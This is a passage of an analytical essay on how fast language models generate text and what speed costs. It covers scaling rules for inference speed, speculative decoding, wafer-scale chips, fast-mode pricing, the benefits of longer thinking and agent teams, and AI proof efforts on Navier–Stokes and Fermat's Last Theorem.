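Erdil compared the square-root rule with published timings of PaLM, a family of Google models from 2022. The versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters took at best 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token. Given the smallest version's time, the rule predicts 11 and 33 milliseconds for the other two. On Nvidia chips, the fastest company serving the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 reached about 400 tokens a second in 2024. From that speed, the rule predicts 135 tokens a second for the 70-billion-parameter version, and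 the fastest company serving it reached about 150.

The formula is less accurate about absolute speeds. It gives a maximum of 966 tokens a second for the smallest Llama 3, more than twice what anyone had achieved, mainly because it leaves out the fixed time needed to start each exchange between chips. This omission matters most for small models, whose passes are short. Erdil also warned against making too much of the agreement on scaling, since several effects the formula omits seem to cancel out.

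Two other comparisons support the rules. Groq's chips have up to 24 times the memory bandwidth of an H100. The cube root of 24 is 2.9, and Groq served the same models two to three times as fast as the fastest Nvidia-based company. Steinhardt reported timings for seven open models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on a single A100. The largest was about 170 times the size of the smallest and 18 times slower, so speed fell roughly with the 0.6 power of size. On one chip, speed should have fallen in proportion to size, but fixed delays probably slowed the smallest models.

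The rule is riskier to apply to untested sizes. For the network of 100 trillion parameters discussed earlier, it gives between three and four tokens a second on H100s, which is less than half the human pace. The ideal figure, with no network delay, was about 40. On that hardware, a brain-sized model that used all its parameters for every token might be a slow, capable mind. But the largest model in Erdil's comparisons was about 200 times smaller, and today's largest models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token.

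#### A small model drafting for a large one

Erdil's full calculation adds network bandwidth, start-up times and more realistic chip speeds. On those assumptions, the fastest company serving Llama 3 70B was running it faster than should have been possible at its price. Erdil concluded that the company must have been using speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in a single pass. The large model keeps the draft up to the first token it rejects, then replaces that token with its own. The rejection rule ensures that the text has exactly the same statistical pattern as if the large model had written all of it.

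Speculative decoding partly avoids the trade-off between speed and quality. A small model quickly drafts tokens and the large model checks them, so the quality stays the same. If the large model accepts each token with a probability of 80 per cent, a draft of five tokens yields about 3.4 usable tokens per pass on average. Erdil calculates that this roughly doubles the speed of the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, from 35 to 71 tokens a second, at a similar cost. The method works because most words in a text are easy to predict, so it should help least with the passages that need the most thought.

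### Steinhardt's forecast

In 2022 Steinhardt described a way to trade throughput for serial speed. The arithmetic in a matrix multiplication scales with three dimensions, but each matrix has only two. If an operator halves all three dimensions, the job splits across eight chips, each doing an eighth of the arithmetic on a quarter of the data. When moving data is the bottleneck, the job finishes in a quarter of the time. That uses twice as much chip time, so tokens come four times as fast and each costs twice as much. Repeating the split would quadruple the speed and double the cost again.

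In 2023, Steinhardt forecast how fast language models would run in 2030. At the time, GPT-4 wrote at about human speed, and the smaller GPT-3.5 was about three times as fast. Steinhardt's median guess was that models in 2030 would run at five times human speed, with a middle range from half to twenty times. An operator willing to pay five times as much per operation could then run a model 25 times faster still, or 125 times human speed. Steinhardt noted that the memory wall tends to leave less room for this tradeoff on newer GPUs.

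Network delay limits speed more severely. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, a summary of Erdil's paper for general readers, gives delay as the reason companies cannot keep quadrupling speed each time they double cost. Using an unofficial description of GPT-4's design, Erdil estimated that the model could generate at most 106 tokens a second on H100s, about 13 times the human pace, even with 460 chips and speculative decoding. Reaching 125 times the human pace would take about 1,000 tokens a second, which no number of H100s could supply for a model of that size.

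### Chips built for speed

By 2026, companies were serving models at close to Steinhardt's higher speed, using different chips. In August, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a version of GPT-5.6 Sol, then its most capable model, that writes up to 750 tokens a second. That is up to 14 times the standard speed, which implies a standard speed of about 54 tokens a second. By the eight-token measure, the standard service ran at six times the human pace, slightly faster than Steinhardt forecast for 2030, and the Ultrafast service ran at about 90 times.

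The Ultrafast service runs on Cerebras chips, each made from a whole wafer, the disc of silicon that other manufacturers cut into many chips. According to Cerebras (2026), the wafer has 44 gigabytes of memory beside its 900,000 processor cores and can read it at 21,000 terabytes a second. At that speed it could read all of its memory in about two millionths of a second, while an H100 would take 24 milliseconds to read its own. GPT-5.6 Sol is too large for one wafer, so its layers are split across several wafers that run one after another. Splitting the layers this way works much better than it would on H100 servers because each wafer finishes its layers so quickly.

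The best independent measurement is for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis timed it at 981 tokens a second on Cerebras hardware (VentureBeat, *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model*, 2026). That was 6.7 times faster than the quickest GPU-based service (about 146 tokens a second) and 23 times faster than the median service (about 43). Cerebras (2025) reported speeds of up to 3,000 tokens a second on its hardware for an OpenAI model with 120 billion parameters. Kimi K2.6 has about eight times as many parameters and runs at about a third of that speed, which is close to what the square-root rule predicts. This may be a coincidence, since Erdil derived the rule for GPUs and for models that use all their parameters for every token.

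Wafer-scale machines are even less suited than any GPU to running a slow, capable mind. If each parameter of Kimi K2.6 takes one byte, at least 23 wafers are needed to hold the model. That many wafers can run it at more than 100 times the human pace, and their buyer would save nothing by running it slowly.

### What speed costs

Companies also sell faster service on ordinary chips. Anthropic's *Fast mode* describes an option that makes Claude Fable 5.2 up to 2.5 times faster for $16 per million tokens read and $80 per million written, double the standard prices of $8 and $40 listed in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The premium has fallen quickly. Anthropic's first fast mode, for the older Claude Opus 4.6, cost six times the standard price for the same 2.5-fold gain, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*.

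OpenAI charges similar premiums for GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November 2026. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* lists fast mode at twice the standard price, and Ultrafast at three times until the end of February 2027 and six times after that. It also lists discounts of 30 per cent for customers who accept an answer within two hours, 40 per cent for those who accept one within eight hours, and 50 per cent for work sent in batches. People can therefore already buy slow answers from a highly capable model, but waiting saves them at most half the price. The discounts probably come from using chips at quiet times, and the model may write just as quickly once it starts.

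Erdil inferred from 2024 prices and speeds that customers valued a token roughly in proportion to the cube of its speed, so a model twice as fast would be worth eight times the price. If that still held, nearly everyone would pay double for a 2.5-fold gain in speed. But in 2026 the software developer Alderson wrote that he knew of no one who used the fast modes from OpenAI and Anthropic for everyday work, and called their prices "eye watering". Customers may have valued speed so highly in 2024 because many models were barely faster than a person can read. Alderson finds 100 tokens a second about as fast as a reader can follow.

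### A smaller model or a faster one

Choosing a smaller model is the older way to get speed, but companies mostly use the savings to lower the price. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* lists fast-mode prices and guaranteed minimum speeds for several generations of its models. OpenAI does not publish their sizes, but the cheaper model in each generation is presumably smaller.

| Larger model | Minimum tokens a second | Price per million tokens written | Cheaper model | Minimum tokens a second | Price per million tokens written |
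|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80 | $40 | GPT-5.6 Luna | 100 | $2.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | 50 | $30 | GPT-5.4 mini | 100 | $9 |
| GPT-5 | 50 | $20 | GPT-5 mini | 80 | $3.60 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80 | $14 | GPT-4.1 nano | 100 | $0.80 |

GPT-5.6 Luna costs about a seventeenth as much as Sol, but its guaranteed speed is only a quarter higher. If price is a rough guide to size, Luna could run about four times as fast as Sol under the square-root rule. OpenAI seems to serve more users on each chip instead. The guaranteed speeds are minimums, so the two models' actual speeds may differ more. Vercel's *GPT-6 Astra (Fast)* reports a median of 84 tokens a second in real use for a model that OpenAI released in September 2026.

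Even the lowest guaranteed speed in the table, 50 tokens a second, is about six times the human pace of eight. Alderson found that companies serving GLM 5.2, an open Chinese model, ran it at speeds from under 30 to 129 tokens a second. Even the slowest of these services was probably faster than human thought, which fits the argument that the market does not supply slow minds.

Running the same model faster leaves its answers unchanged. Anthropic describes fast mode as the same model with the same quality, and Cerebras runs GPT-5.6 Sol with the same parameters, number format and reasoning settings as OpenAI's standard service. A smaller model gives different answers, and often worse ones. In February 2026, the programmer Simon Willison asked a small, fast OpenAI coding model, which was supposed to write about 1,000 tokens a second, and the slower, full-sized model to draw a pelican riding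 a bicycle. He judged the full-sized model's drawing "a lot better" (Willison, 2026). One drawing is weak evidence, but OpenAI also wrote in August that real-time speed had typically meant choosing a smaller or more specialised model.

A model can run faster if it keeps all its parameters but stores each one less precisely, though this can make its answers slightly worse. Erdil calculated that Llama 3 70B would run at 83 tokens a second with two-byte parameters, 99 with one-byte parameters and 122 with half-byte parameters, and that the price would fall as the parameters shrank.

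The loss from choosing a cheaper model may also be small and short-lived. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), GPT-6.2 Sol came within half a percentage point of GPT-6.2 Astra on a coding benchmark, at about a fifth of the cost per task. On OpenAI's test of everyday tasks, Sol beat GPT-6 Astra, which had been the top model ten weeks earlier, at about a seventh of the cost. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* still recommends Astra for the hardest projects. Users whose tasks the cheaper model can handle lose almost nothing by choosing it, and the range of such tasks seems to grow every few months.

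Alderson, writing as a user, found that when only a few large, slow models were good enough, a faster one saved no time because its broken work had to be redone. Once models of about the quality of Claude Opus 4.6 could handle most daily tasks, Alderson began to choose by speed, and went back to Opus after finding the more capable Fable too slow. Speed mattered more than quality only once quality passed a threshold, which would be higher for a user with harder problems.

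#### When the rest of the work takes over

A faster model speeds up only the part of a task that it does. In an example from Alderson, one round of work with a coding assistant takes 65 seconds: the model writes for 40 seconds, programs run for 15 and a person checks the work for 10. If the model writes five times as fast, the round takes 33 seconds, about half as long. Even if the model wrote instantly, the round would still take 25 seconds.

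Cerebras found the same effect in its own tests. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote up to 14 times faster in Ultrafast mode, but finished a set of legal, financial and engineering tasks only 5.6 times faster. It was 6.9 times faster on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge that involves little besides the model's own thinking. If the model wrote 14 times as fast throughout the office tasks, steps other than writing must have taken up about a ninth of the original time. This favours quality over very high speed, since extra speed helps a user little when the model spends most of its time waiting for other programs and people.

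### How much faster models could become

Alderson expects good models to run at 500 tokens a second or more in 2027, partly because the next generation of GPUs will have at least twice the memory bandwidth. Erdil's cube-root rule suggests that doubling bandwidth alone would make a model only about 25 per cent faster when it has a short conversation to read, though the gain would be larger with a long one. In Erdil's calculations, each new generation of Nvidia chips raised speed by about 25 per cent at a fixed cost and halved the number of chips needed. On that trend, making a model ten times faster would take about ten generations of GPUs.

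Gwern, in *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, argues that changing the model as well as the hardware could bring much larger gains. The starting point is a demonstration in which Cerebras chips ran a 70-billion-parameter Llama model at 1,500 tokens a second and finished a programming task in 1.5 seconds. Gwern would not be surprised if the same task could take about 10 milliseconds, 150 times less, if engineers combined several methods:

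- Distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one, so that it keeps much of the ability with far less computation. Engineers can also distil a long chain of reasoning into a few passes.
- Pruning removes the parameters or whole parts of a network that contribute least. Fusing several layers into one wide layer would help too, and this fits Erdil's finding that extra layers slow a model down more than extra width.
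- A much larger vocabulary of tokens, with programming languages designed for it, would let a model write a whole program in a handful of tokens.
- Chip makers could build one model's parameters permanently into the circuits, and run the chip at a higher clock speed with extreme cooling.

Gwern's estimate assumes that these gains multiply, but no one has tried all the methods together. Some of the gains overlap, since a model with very few layers benefits less from faster links between layers. Most of the methods also change the model, so its answers would differ from the original's. Distilled models do well on tasks like the ones they learned to imitate, but they may fail on unusual problems that the larger model could solve. A chip with built-in parameters could only ever run one model, which is a serious drawback when better models appear every few months. Gwern proposes making up for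 lost quality by running ten copies of the fast model at once and keeping the best answer.

Gwern took such speeds seriously because a machine can have a large advantage over people without being smarter. A robot hand with a high-speed camera can win every game of rock-paper-scissors, because it detects the shape its opponent is forming and responds before the opponent has finished. This takes no insight, so Vinge's fast dog could in principle do it too. In financial trading, being a billionth of a second faster can decide who profits. Speed can make up for a lot of missing ability in contests like these, but Gwern doubted that anyone would ever need a complicated program written in a few milliseconds.

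## Buying quality with thinking time

Tokens per second measures how fast a model writes, but users also wait for everything the model writes before its answer. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, which reasoned for thousands of tokens before replying. This made it far more capable than earlier models, according to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*. Users can now often choose how long a model thinks.

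A mind that gets better results by working longer doesn't need a computer with more memory, which is a serious problem for the argument from hardware balance. How serious depends on how much the extra time improves the results.

### Four ways to think for longer

The simplest way to get better answers from more time is a longer chain of reasoning. Ten times as much reasoning takes ten times as long, and 100,000 tokens take about half an hour at 50 tokens a second. Longer reasoning also uses more memory. On Erdil's figures for Mistral Large 2, the working data for one conversation would take up as much memory as the model's parameters at about 680,000 tokens. Very long reasoning therefore needs extra memory, unless the model summarises its earlier work and discards the rest, which risks losing something important.

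A model can also attempt a problem many times and keep the best answer. The attempts can run in parallel, so they use throughput but add almost no serial time. Each attempt adds only its own working data to the chips' memory. If each attempt has a one in ten chance of success, 22 attempts have a 90 per cent chance of including a correct answer, but they are almost useless if each has a one in a million chance. *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (2025) cites work by Brown and colleagues in which performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of attempts. One likely reason is that tests mix questions of many difficulties, so each tenfold increase in attempts lets the model solve another group of questions.

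Repeated attempts help only if something can recognise the right answer. A computer can check a formal proof or run a program's tests, but most questions have no such check. Voting, which takes the most common answer, fails if the model usually makes the same mistake. *Cost-of-Pass*, which compares models by the expected cost of a correct answer, found that voting and asking a model to criticise and revise its own answer rarely improved accuracy enough to justify their price.

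In search, a program evaluates its work before finishing it. It generates several possible next steps, scores them, drops the weak ones and continues from the rest, much as a chess program does with moves. The branches can run in parallel, but each step has to wait for the one before, so search uses both throughput and serial time. For most problems, scoring is the hard part, because it is difficult to tell whether an unfinished argument will succeed.

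The fourth way is a team of agents, which are copies of a model that can use tools and work on their own. The agents divide up a task, and each keeps only its own part in working memory. Epoch AI argues that a single agent could not make good use of as many tokens as a team can, because models perform poorly on very long texts.

| Method | Serial time | Throughput used | Working memory |
|---|---|---|---|
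| Longer reasoning | Rises in proportion | Rises in proportion | Grows with every token |
| Many attempts | Hardly changes | Rises with the number of attempts | A separate set for each attempt |
| Search | Rises with the number of steps | Rises with the number of branches | Branches can share their common beginning |
| Team of agents | Falls if the work divides well | Usually rises | A separate, smaller set for each agent |

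### What more agents add

Claude Research, a search tool from Anthropic, runs several agents at once. Epoch AI reports that it uses 3.75 times as many tokens as a single agent and 15 times as many as an ordinary chat. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent* reports that it did 90.2 per cent better than one copy of Claude Opus 4 in Anthropic's own tests. Token use explained about 80 per cent of the differences in performance, so the benefit may have come largely from extra thinking rather than from cooperation.

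The gains from adding more agents soon shrink. Understanding AI reports that Claude Opus 5.5 improved most when Anthropic went from one agent to ten. With two hours to work, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time, so the large team's main advantage in that test was speed.

The philosopher Toby Ord estimated how many extra tokens teams of GPT-5.6 Sol agents use to achieve that saving. He used a formula from economics in which *N* workers do *N*^λ times as much work as one in the same time. If λ is 1, output grows in proportion to the number of workers. Ord put λ between 0.5 and 0.7, which is also typical of human teams. On that estimate, 100 agents would finish a job 10 to 25 times faster than one agent, but would use 4 to 10 times as many tokens.

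Some evidence suggests that teams of agents can improve results as well as save time. Understanding AI describes September 2026 tests by researchers at Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley, in which teams scored higher than single agents on some benchmarks even when the single agent had plenty of time. The single agent failed one task completely. Limited working memory could explain this, since a lone agent can lose track of a long job however much time it has. The tests covered only a few tasks, and using a team helped most where agents could check their progress along the way.

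A company can also combine the two kinds of mind, saving the slow, capable one for the decisions that need it. Cursor, a maker of coding tools, had agents rebuild the database program SQLite using only its 835-page manual. Powerful models planned the work, and faster, cheaper ones wrote the code. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* reports that Cursor credits the result more to dividing the context than to working in parallel. Anthropic recommends a similar arrangement for its models. When Claude Fable 5 planned and the cheaper Sonnet 5 carried out the plan, the pair reached 96 per cent of Fable 5's score on a web-research test at 46 per cent of the cost, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost*.

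### Where the curves flatten

Extra thinking stops helping almost immediately on easy questions. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) tested a reasoning model on GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH-500 (competition problems). The model was as accurate with 256 tokens of thinking, the smallest amount tested, as with no limit. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) compared 19 open models and found that scores on these two tests levelled off below 10 million billion operations per question. An H100 GPU could do that many operations in about ten seconds.

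Harder tests leave more room for improvement. The 19 open models needed much more computation before their scores levelled off on two commonly used tests, AIME (a difficult American high-school mathematics contest) and GPQA (expert-level science questions). *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) measured two models with 32 billion parameters on 60 AIME problems, raising the token limit from 500 to 16,000. *ReasonLab* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions with reasoning switched off and on, and then with larger allowances.

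| Test | Change in thinking | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, GPT-5.4 (*ReasonLab*) | Reasoning switched on | Up 12.74 points |
| Multiple choice, Claude Sonnet 4 (*ReasonLab*) | Reasoning switched on | Up 2.10 points |
| Multiple choice, four model families (*ReasonLab*) | Allowance raised 8 times | Up 0.48 to 2.10 points |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1-32B (*When More Thinking Hurts*) | Allowance raised 24 times | Rose from 28.2 per cent to a peak |
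| AIME, DeepSeek-R1-32B (*When More Thinking Hurts*) | Allowance raised further, to 32 times | Fell from the peak |

The third row understates how much thinking can help, because at a medium setting the models used only 7 to 20 per cent of their allowance, so raising it changed little. Forcing a model to think longer can also hurt. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that the maximum setting lowered the accuracy of DeepSeek V4 Pro on GPQA's hardest questions and of GPT-5.2 on a coding test. A model may reach the right answer and then abandon it as it keeps thinking. But on the puzzles in *PetriBench* (2026), which involve systems that change step by step, more effort consistently improved scores, with smaller gains as effort increased.

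The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, describes many of these curves as roughly logarithmic, so that each tenfold increase in computation adds about the same number of points. If a model gains five points each time, gaining 20 points would take 10,000 times as much computation. A one-minute answer would then take about a week if the thinking has to happen in sequence. A user might accept even that wait for a valuable answer. Once a curve flattens completely, though, more thinking time no longer improves the answer.

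How soon the gains from extra thinking time level off depends on the model. In tests of exploiting software flaws, discussed in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5*, Opus 5 was close to Mythos 5, a more capable model, when both had two hours, but fell behind when both had six. In tests by the evaluator METR, GPT-4o seemed to level off at tasks that take a person about ten minutes, however many tokens it used, while GPT-5 reached tasks that take more than two hours. De Groot's comparison of Euwe with a strong amateur suggests the same pattern in chess players. Language models gain more from extra time than the amateur did, but much less reliably than a chess program.

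MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes an experiment in which Kirgis and colleagues gave leading AI agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on the central questions of two unpublished research papers. The agents did the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The papers' original researchers scored the results 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents backtracked badly, misjudged what was worth publishing and were uncreative when a research design turned out to be flawed. More of the same thinking probably wouldn't have fixed those faults.

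### Substituting thinking for training

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured the trade-off between training and thinking time before reasoning models existed. Jones trained networks of many sizes to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. The networks chose moves by search, as AlphaZero does, so Jones could vary both the computation used for training and the computation used for each move. A player with a tenth of another's training could play equally well by searching about ten times as much.

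Search works unusually well in Hex because the game has exact rules and a clear winner. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, looked at a wider range of systems. Some techniques, such as having a model reason step by step, improve a finished model by using more computation for each answer. Others, such as pruning, reduce the computation needed for each answer but require more beforehand. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* quotes their rule of thumb that each technique can cut the computation for either training or inference by about a factor of ten in exchange for more of the other. Villalobos and Atkinson also pointed out that a company could use this trade to run a more capable but slow or expensive system for itself or a few customers before it could afford to offer one widely.

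That head start can be limited. Anthropic reported in *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork* that Claude Fable 5 at low effort often matched or beat its earlier models at their highest effort. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Research, moving from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 helped more than giving Sonnet 3.7 twice as many tokens. If each new generation improves results as much as a large increase in thinking time would, a slow system gives its owner early access to abilities that faster systems will soon have.

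Training is expensive too. Ord told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that halving a model's remaining error takes about a million times as much computing power. But a company pays for training once and for thinking time on every question, so extra thinking makes most sense for a few valuable problems and a better model for millions of ordinary ones. The Epoch AI analysis concludes that companies should spend similar amounts on training and thinking time where one can replace the other.

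### Do better minds slow down to human pace?

While GPT-4 was still a leading model, the AI forecaster Matthew Barnett argued in an online exchange that people would choose quality over speed. Many people already preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5, even though it wrote more slowly. Barnett expected this to continue as models took on larger, more complex problems. For tasks that hold up important economic decisions, he guessed that people would let models slow to within 10 to 100 times human speed. For some very important tasks, AIs might even think more slowly than people, because the quality of the decision would matter so much.

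The person replying said that many users would prefer models that write much faster than people, sometimes at the expense of quality. They added that an economy doubling in size every few weeks would need AIs that think far faster than people do, because it would have to design and build things extremely quickly. Barnett answered that physical limits could favour either side, and that the outcome would depend on how steeply speed and quality trade off.

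Better models have since become faster, though the Ultrafast version of GPT-5.6 Sol, at about 90 times the human pace, is still within Barnett's range. But the drift towards human pace has not appeared in tokens per second.

Barnett's argument is stronger if speed means the time until a finished answer. Users now let models reason for minutes and teams of models work for days, accepting long delays for better results. They haven't had to choose a model that generates tokens more slowly, because the same fast model can write more tokens. They now partly decide between speed and quality through the setting for each question, rather than only when they buy a model.

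### Can a model be capable and slower than a person?

A commenter in a later discussion of reasoning models argued that if a model can solve a difficult problem at all, it will probably solve it faster than a person.

1. Suppose a capable person needs one month. A less capable person who has failed after 20 years probably won't succeed after 40. So 20 years, or 240 times as long as the capable person needed, is roughly the limit of useful thinking.
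2. A large model writes about 100 tokens a second, day and night. A person thinks at perhaps one token a second for eight hours a day, which is 300 times slower.
3. Even a model that needs 240 times as much thinking would therefore finish in about 24 days.

Another participant replied that gains from thinking are logarithmic, so the fair comparison is between multiples of thinking time. Someone who fails after 100 months might succeed after 10,000, but human experience can't settle this because nobody has ever thought about a problem for 800 years. The commenter agreed that it couldn't, but expected the gains to level off before then, and added that a problem that breaks down into easier ones wasn't so difficult in the first place.

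The conclusion depends heavily on how fast humans are assumed to think. At eight tokens a second, the pace Steinhardt used, the model's speed advantage falls from 300 to about 38, and a model that needs 240 times as much thinking would be slow but capable, taking more than six months. At Ultrafast speed the advantage recovers to about 280, and the model would finish in about 26 days. So the claim is fairly safe on the fastest hardware of 2026 but doubtful on standard services, provided the reasoning has to happen in sequence. If it can run in parallel, a large company can make the model faster still.

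### Navier–Stokes in 88 hours

In September 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model settled one of the best-known open problems in mathematics. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether a smooth flow can break down under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The model proved that it can by constructing a vortex whose speed becomes infinite in a finite time under a smooth outside force. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to turn it into a form that a computer could check.

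The effort used about 130 billion output tokens. If all 10,000 agents ran for the whole time, each wrote about 13 million tokens, or about 40 a second. That is five times the human pace of eight tokens a second, so each agent was fairly fast but not extraordinary. The agents sent 2.7 million messages, about three an hour each, so they mostly worked alone. At the human pace, 130 billion tokens would be about 2,300 working years of thought. Human thinking could be up to ten times denser than that pace suggests, which would cut the figure to as little as about 200 years.

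OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it attempted would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. The Navier–Stokes share would be $6.5 million, or about $3,000 for each working year of human-pace thought. People would have needed more money and more time to do that much thinking.

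One copy of the model might have managed it alone, given long enough. The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said he wouldn't give even 10 per cent of the credit to the use of many agents, and that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well. OpenAI hadn't tested this because such runs are expensive. If Ord's estimate applied to this model and to a team of this size, which is a long extrapolation, a single copy would have needed between one and six years. In that case, how fast the model could do the same work would have depended on how many copies its owner could afford to run.

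The result strongly supports the commenter, since the model was much faster than the people who had worked on the problem. The comparison is imperfect, though, because OpenAI staff chose which versions of the problem to set, moved agents to the most promising one and passed useful ideas between groups. They also started because of a rumour that two prize problems had been solved. The rumour concerned the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI recognises their priority on a related result and says that nobody involved in its own effort saw their work beforehand.

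### Fermat's Last Theorem, twice

Andrew Wiles published a 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995. Anthropic reports that people expected it to take years to turn the proof into a form that a computer could check. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had a five-year grant to do this, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Dozens of Claude agents finished in 11 days in August 2026, using about six billion output tokens, which is about 100 working years of thought at the human pace.

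The agents failed in their early attempts because they lost track of the project. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform with a shared map that linked each statement to the smaller ones it depended on. Extra time alone had not been enough. The agents needed to record the state of the project outside their working memory, which takes few resources and doesn't require a chip with more memory.

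*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second run with 1,000 agents that took 28.7 hours and about two billion tokens. It was nine times faster than the first run, used a third of the tokens and had three times the throughput. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of team size, because the agents also used a newer model and started with 59 intermediate milestones and 47 lemmas that the first run had already proved.

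The second run also shows that one hard part can determine how long a whole team takes. According to iXBT's Russian news report *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026), the team proved three of the 60 statements in the first 27 minutes. The lead agent then put off 47 that seemed too hard and sent almost everyone to the remaining ten, which took about 70 minutes. The hardest statement was the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, which one agent had given less than a 1 per cent chance of completion. About 750 agents broke it into 2,418 smaller tasks, nested up to ten levels deep, and finished it after 28.4 hours. Lean, the proof-checking program, confirmed the whole proof 18 minutes later.

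Both Fermat runs fit the commenter's claim, but they were favourable cases for teams because Lean checked every step and the agents already had a human proof to follow. Buzzard said the achievement reveals nothing about mathematics itself. The Navier–Stokes result is better evidence of new ideas, but its answer could also be checked. Neither case shows that more time can produce good judgement on a question that nobody can check.

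### Cases where people were quicker or cheaper

The chess programs of 1997 were capable but slow, and so were more recent systems that attempted problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced that its AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 systems had solved four of that year's six problems. They solved one within minutes but took up to three days on others, while contestants get nine hours for all six. This slow but capable stage lasted about a year, until one of the company's Gemini models solved five of the next year's six problems within the contestants' time limit.

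Another example is the preview of OpenAI's o3 model, which wrote about as much text as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to solve one puzzle. Ord said his ten-year-old child could solve the puzzle in a couple of minutes, and he thought a person would do it online for less than $5. At 50 tokens a second, a single copy would need nearly two weeks to write that much, so the work had to run in parallel to finish in a reasonable time. OpenAI used high throughput to reach human-level performance, and this cost far more than a person would have charged.

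These cases contradict the strong claim that an AI that can do a task at all does it faster than people. They also show that slow systems get little notice because developers usually release a system only once it is fast and cheap enough for customers, and by then the slow version has existed for months as a demonstration.

### What forecasting models assume

A forecast of when human-level AI will arrive depends on whether a slow or expensive system counts. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines an "automated coder" partly by its efficiency. A critic of its model imagined AI reaching that level in 2031 but becoming affordable only in 2035. Under the project's definition, the automated coder would arrive in 2035, and the 2031 system would be a very expensive imitation. The project's forecasters expect the gap to be short, because the price of a given ability usually falls quickly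 once someone has reached it. If prices fell tenfold a year, a system that cost 100 times as much as a person would match the person's cost in two years.

Greenblatt's calculation about the first expert-level AIs accounted for this expensive stage. Other forecasts begin after it, with very large numbers of AI workers. Naam quotes a paper by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth about the equivalent of "millions of top-notch human researchers". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written about a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" working much faster than people. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), the AI researcher Paul Christiano says there could soon be billions of agents that are better than the best people at almost everything and also think much faster.

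These forecasts also have to assume how much each extra copy adds. In Eth and Davidson's illustrative model, twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers. Alan Chan and colleagues assume that doubling research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast. Ord estimates that, for GPT-5.6 Sol, doubling a team makes it only 1.4 to 1.6 times as productive. Ord's figure measures the work a team gets through, while the others measure research progress, so they aren't exactly comparable, but the gap becomes very large over many doublings.

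Naam prefers the lower estimates and thinks that extra agents will bring much more speed than intelligence. He cites OpenAI, where tokens per researcher rose 124-fold while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. Experiments also need chips and time to run, so the small rise in experiments may reflect those limits more than the agents' thinking. Brown does not expect AI to make AI research 100 times faster any time soon, but he thinks a threefold speed-up is possible. Even that would shorten the time during which the best available mind is slow, because the next model would arrive sooner.
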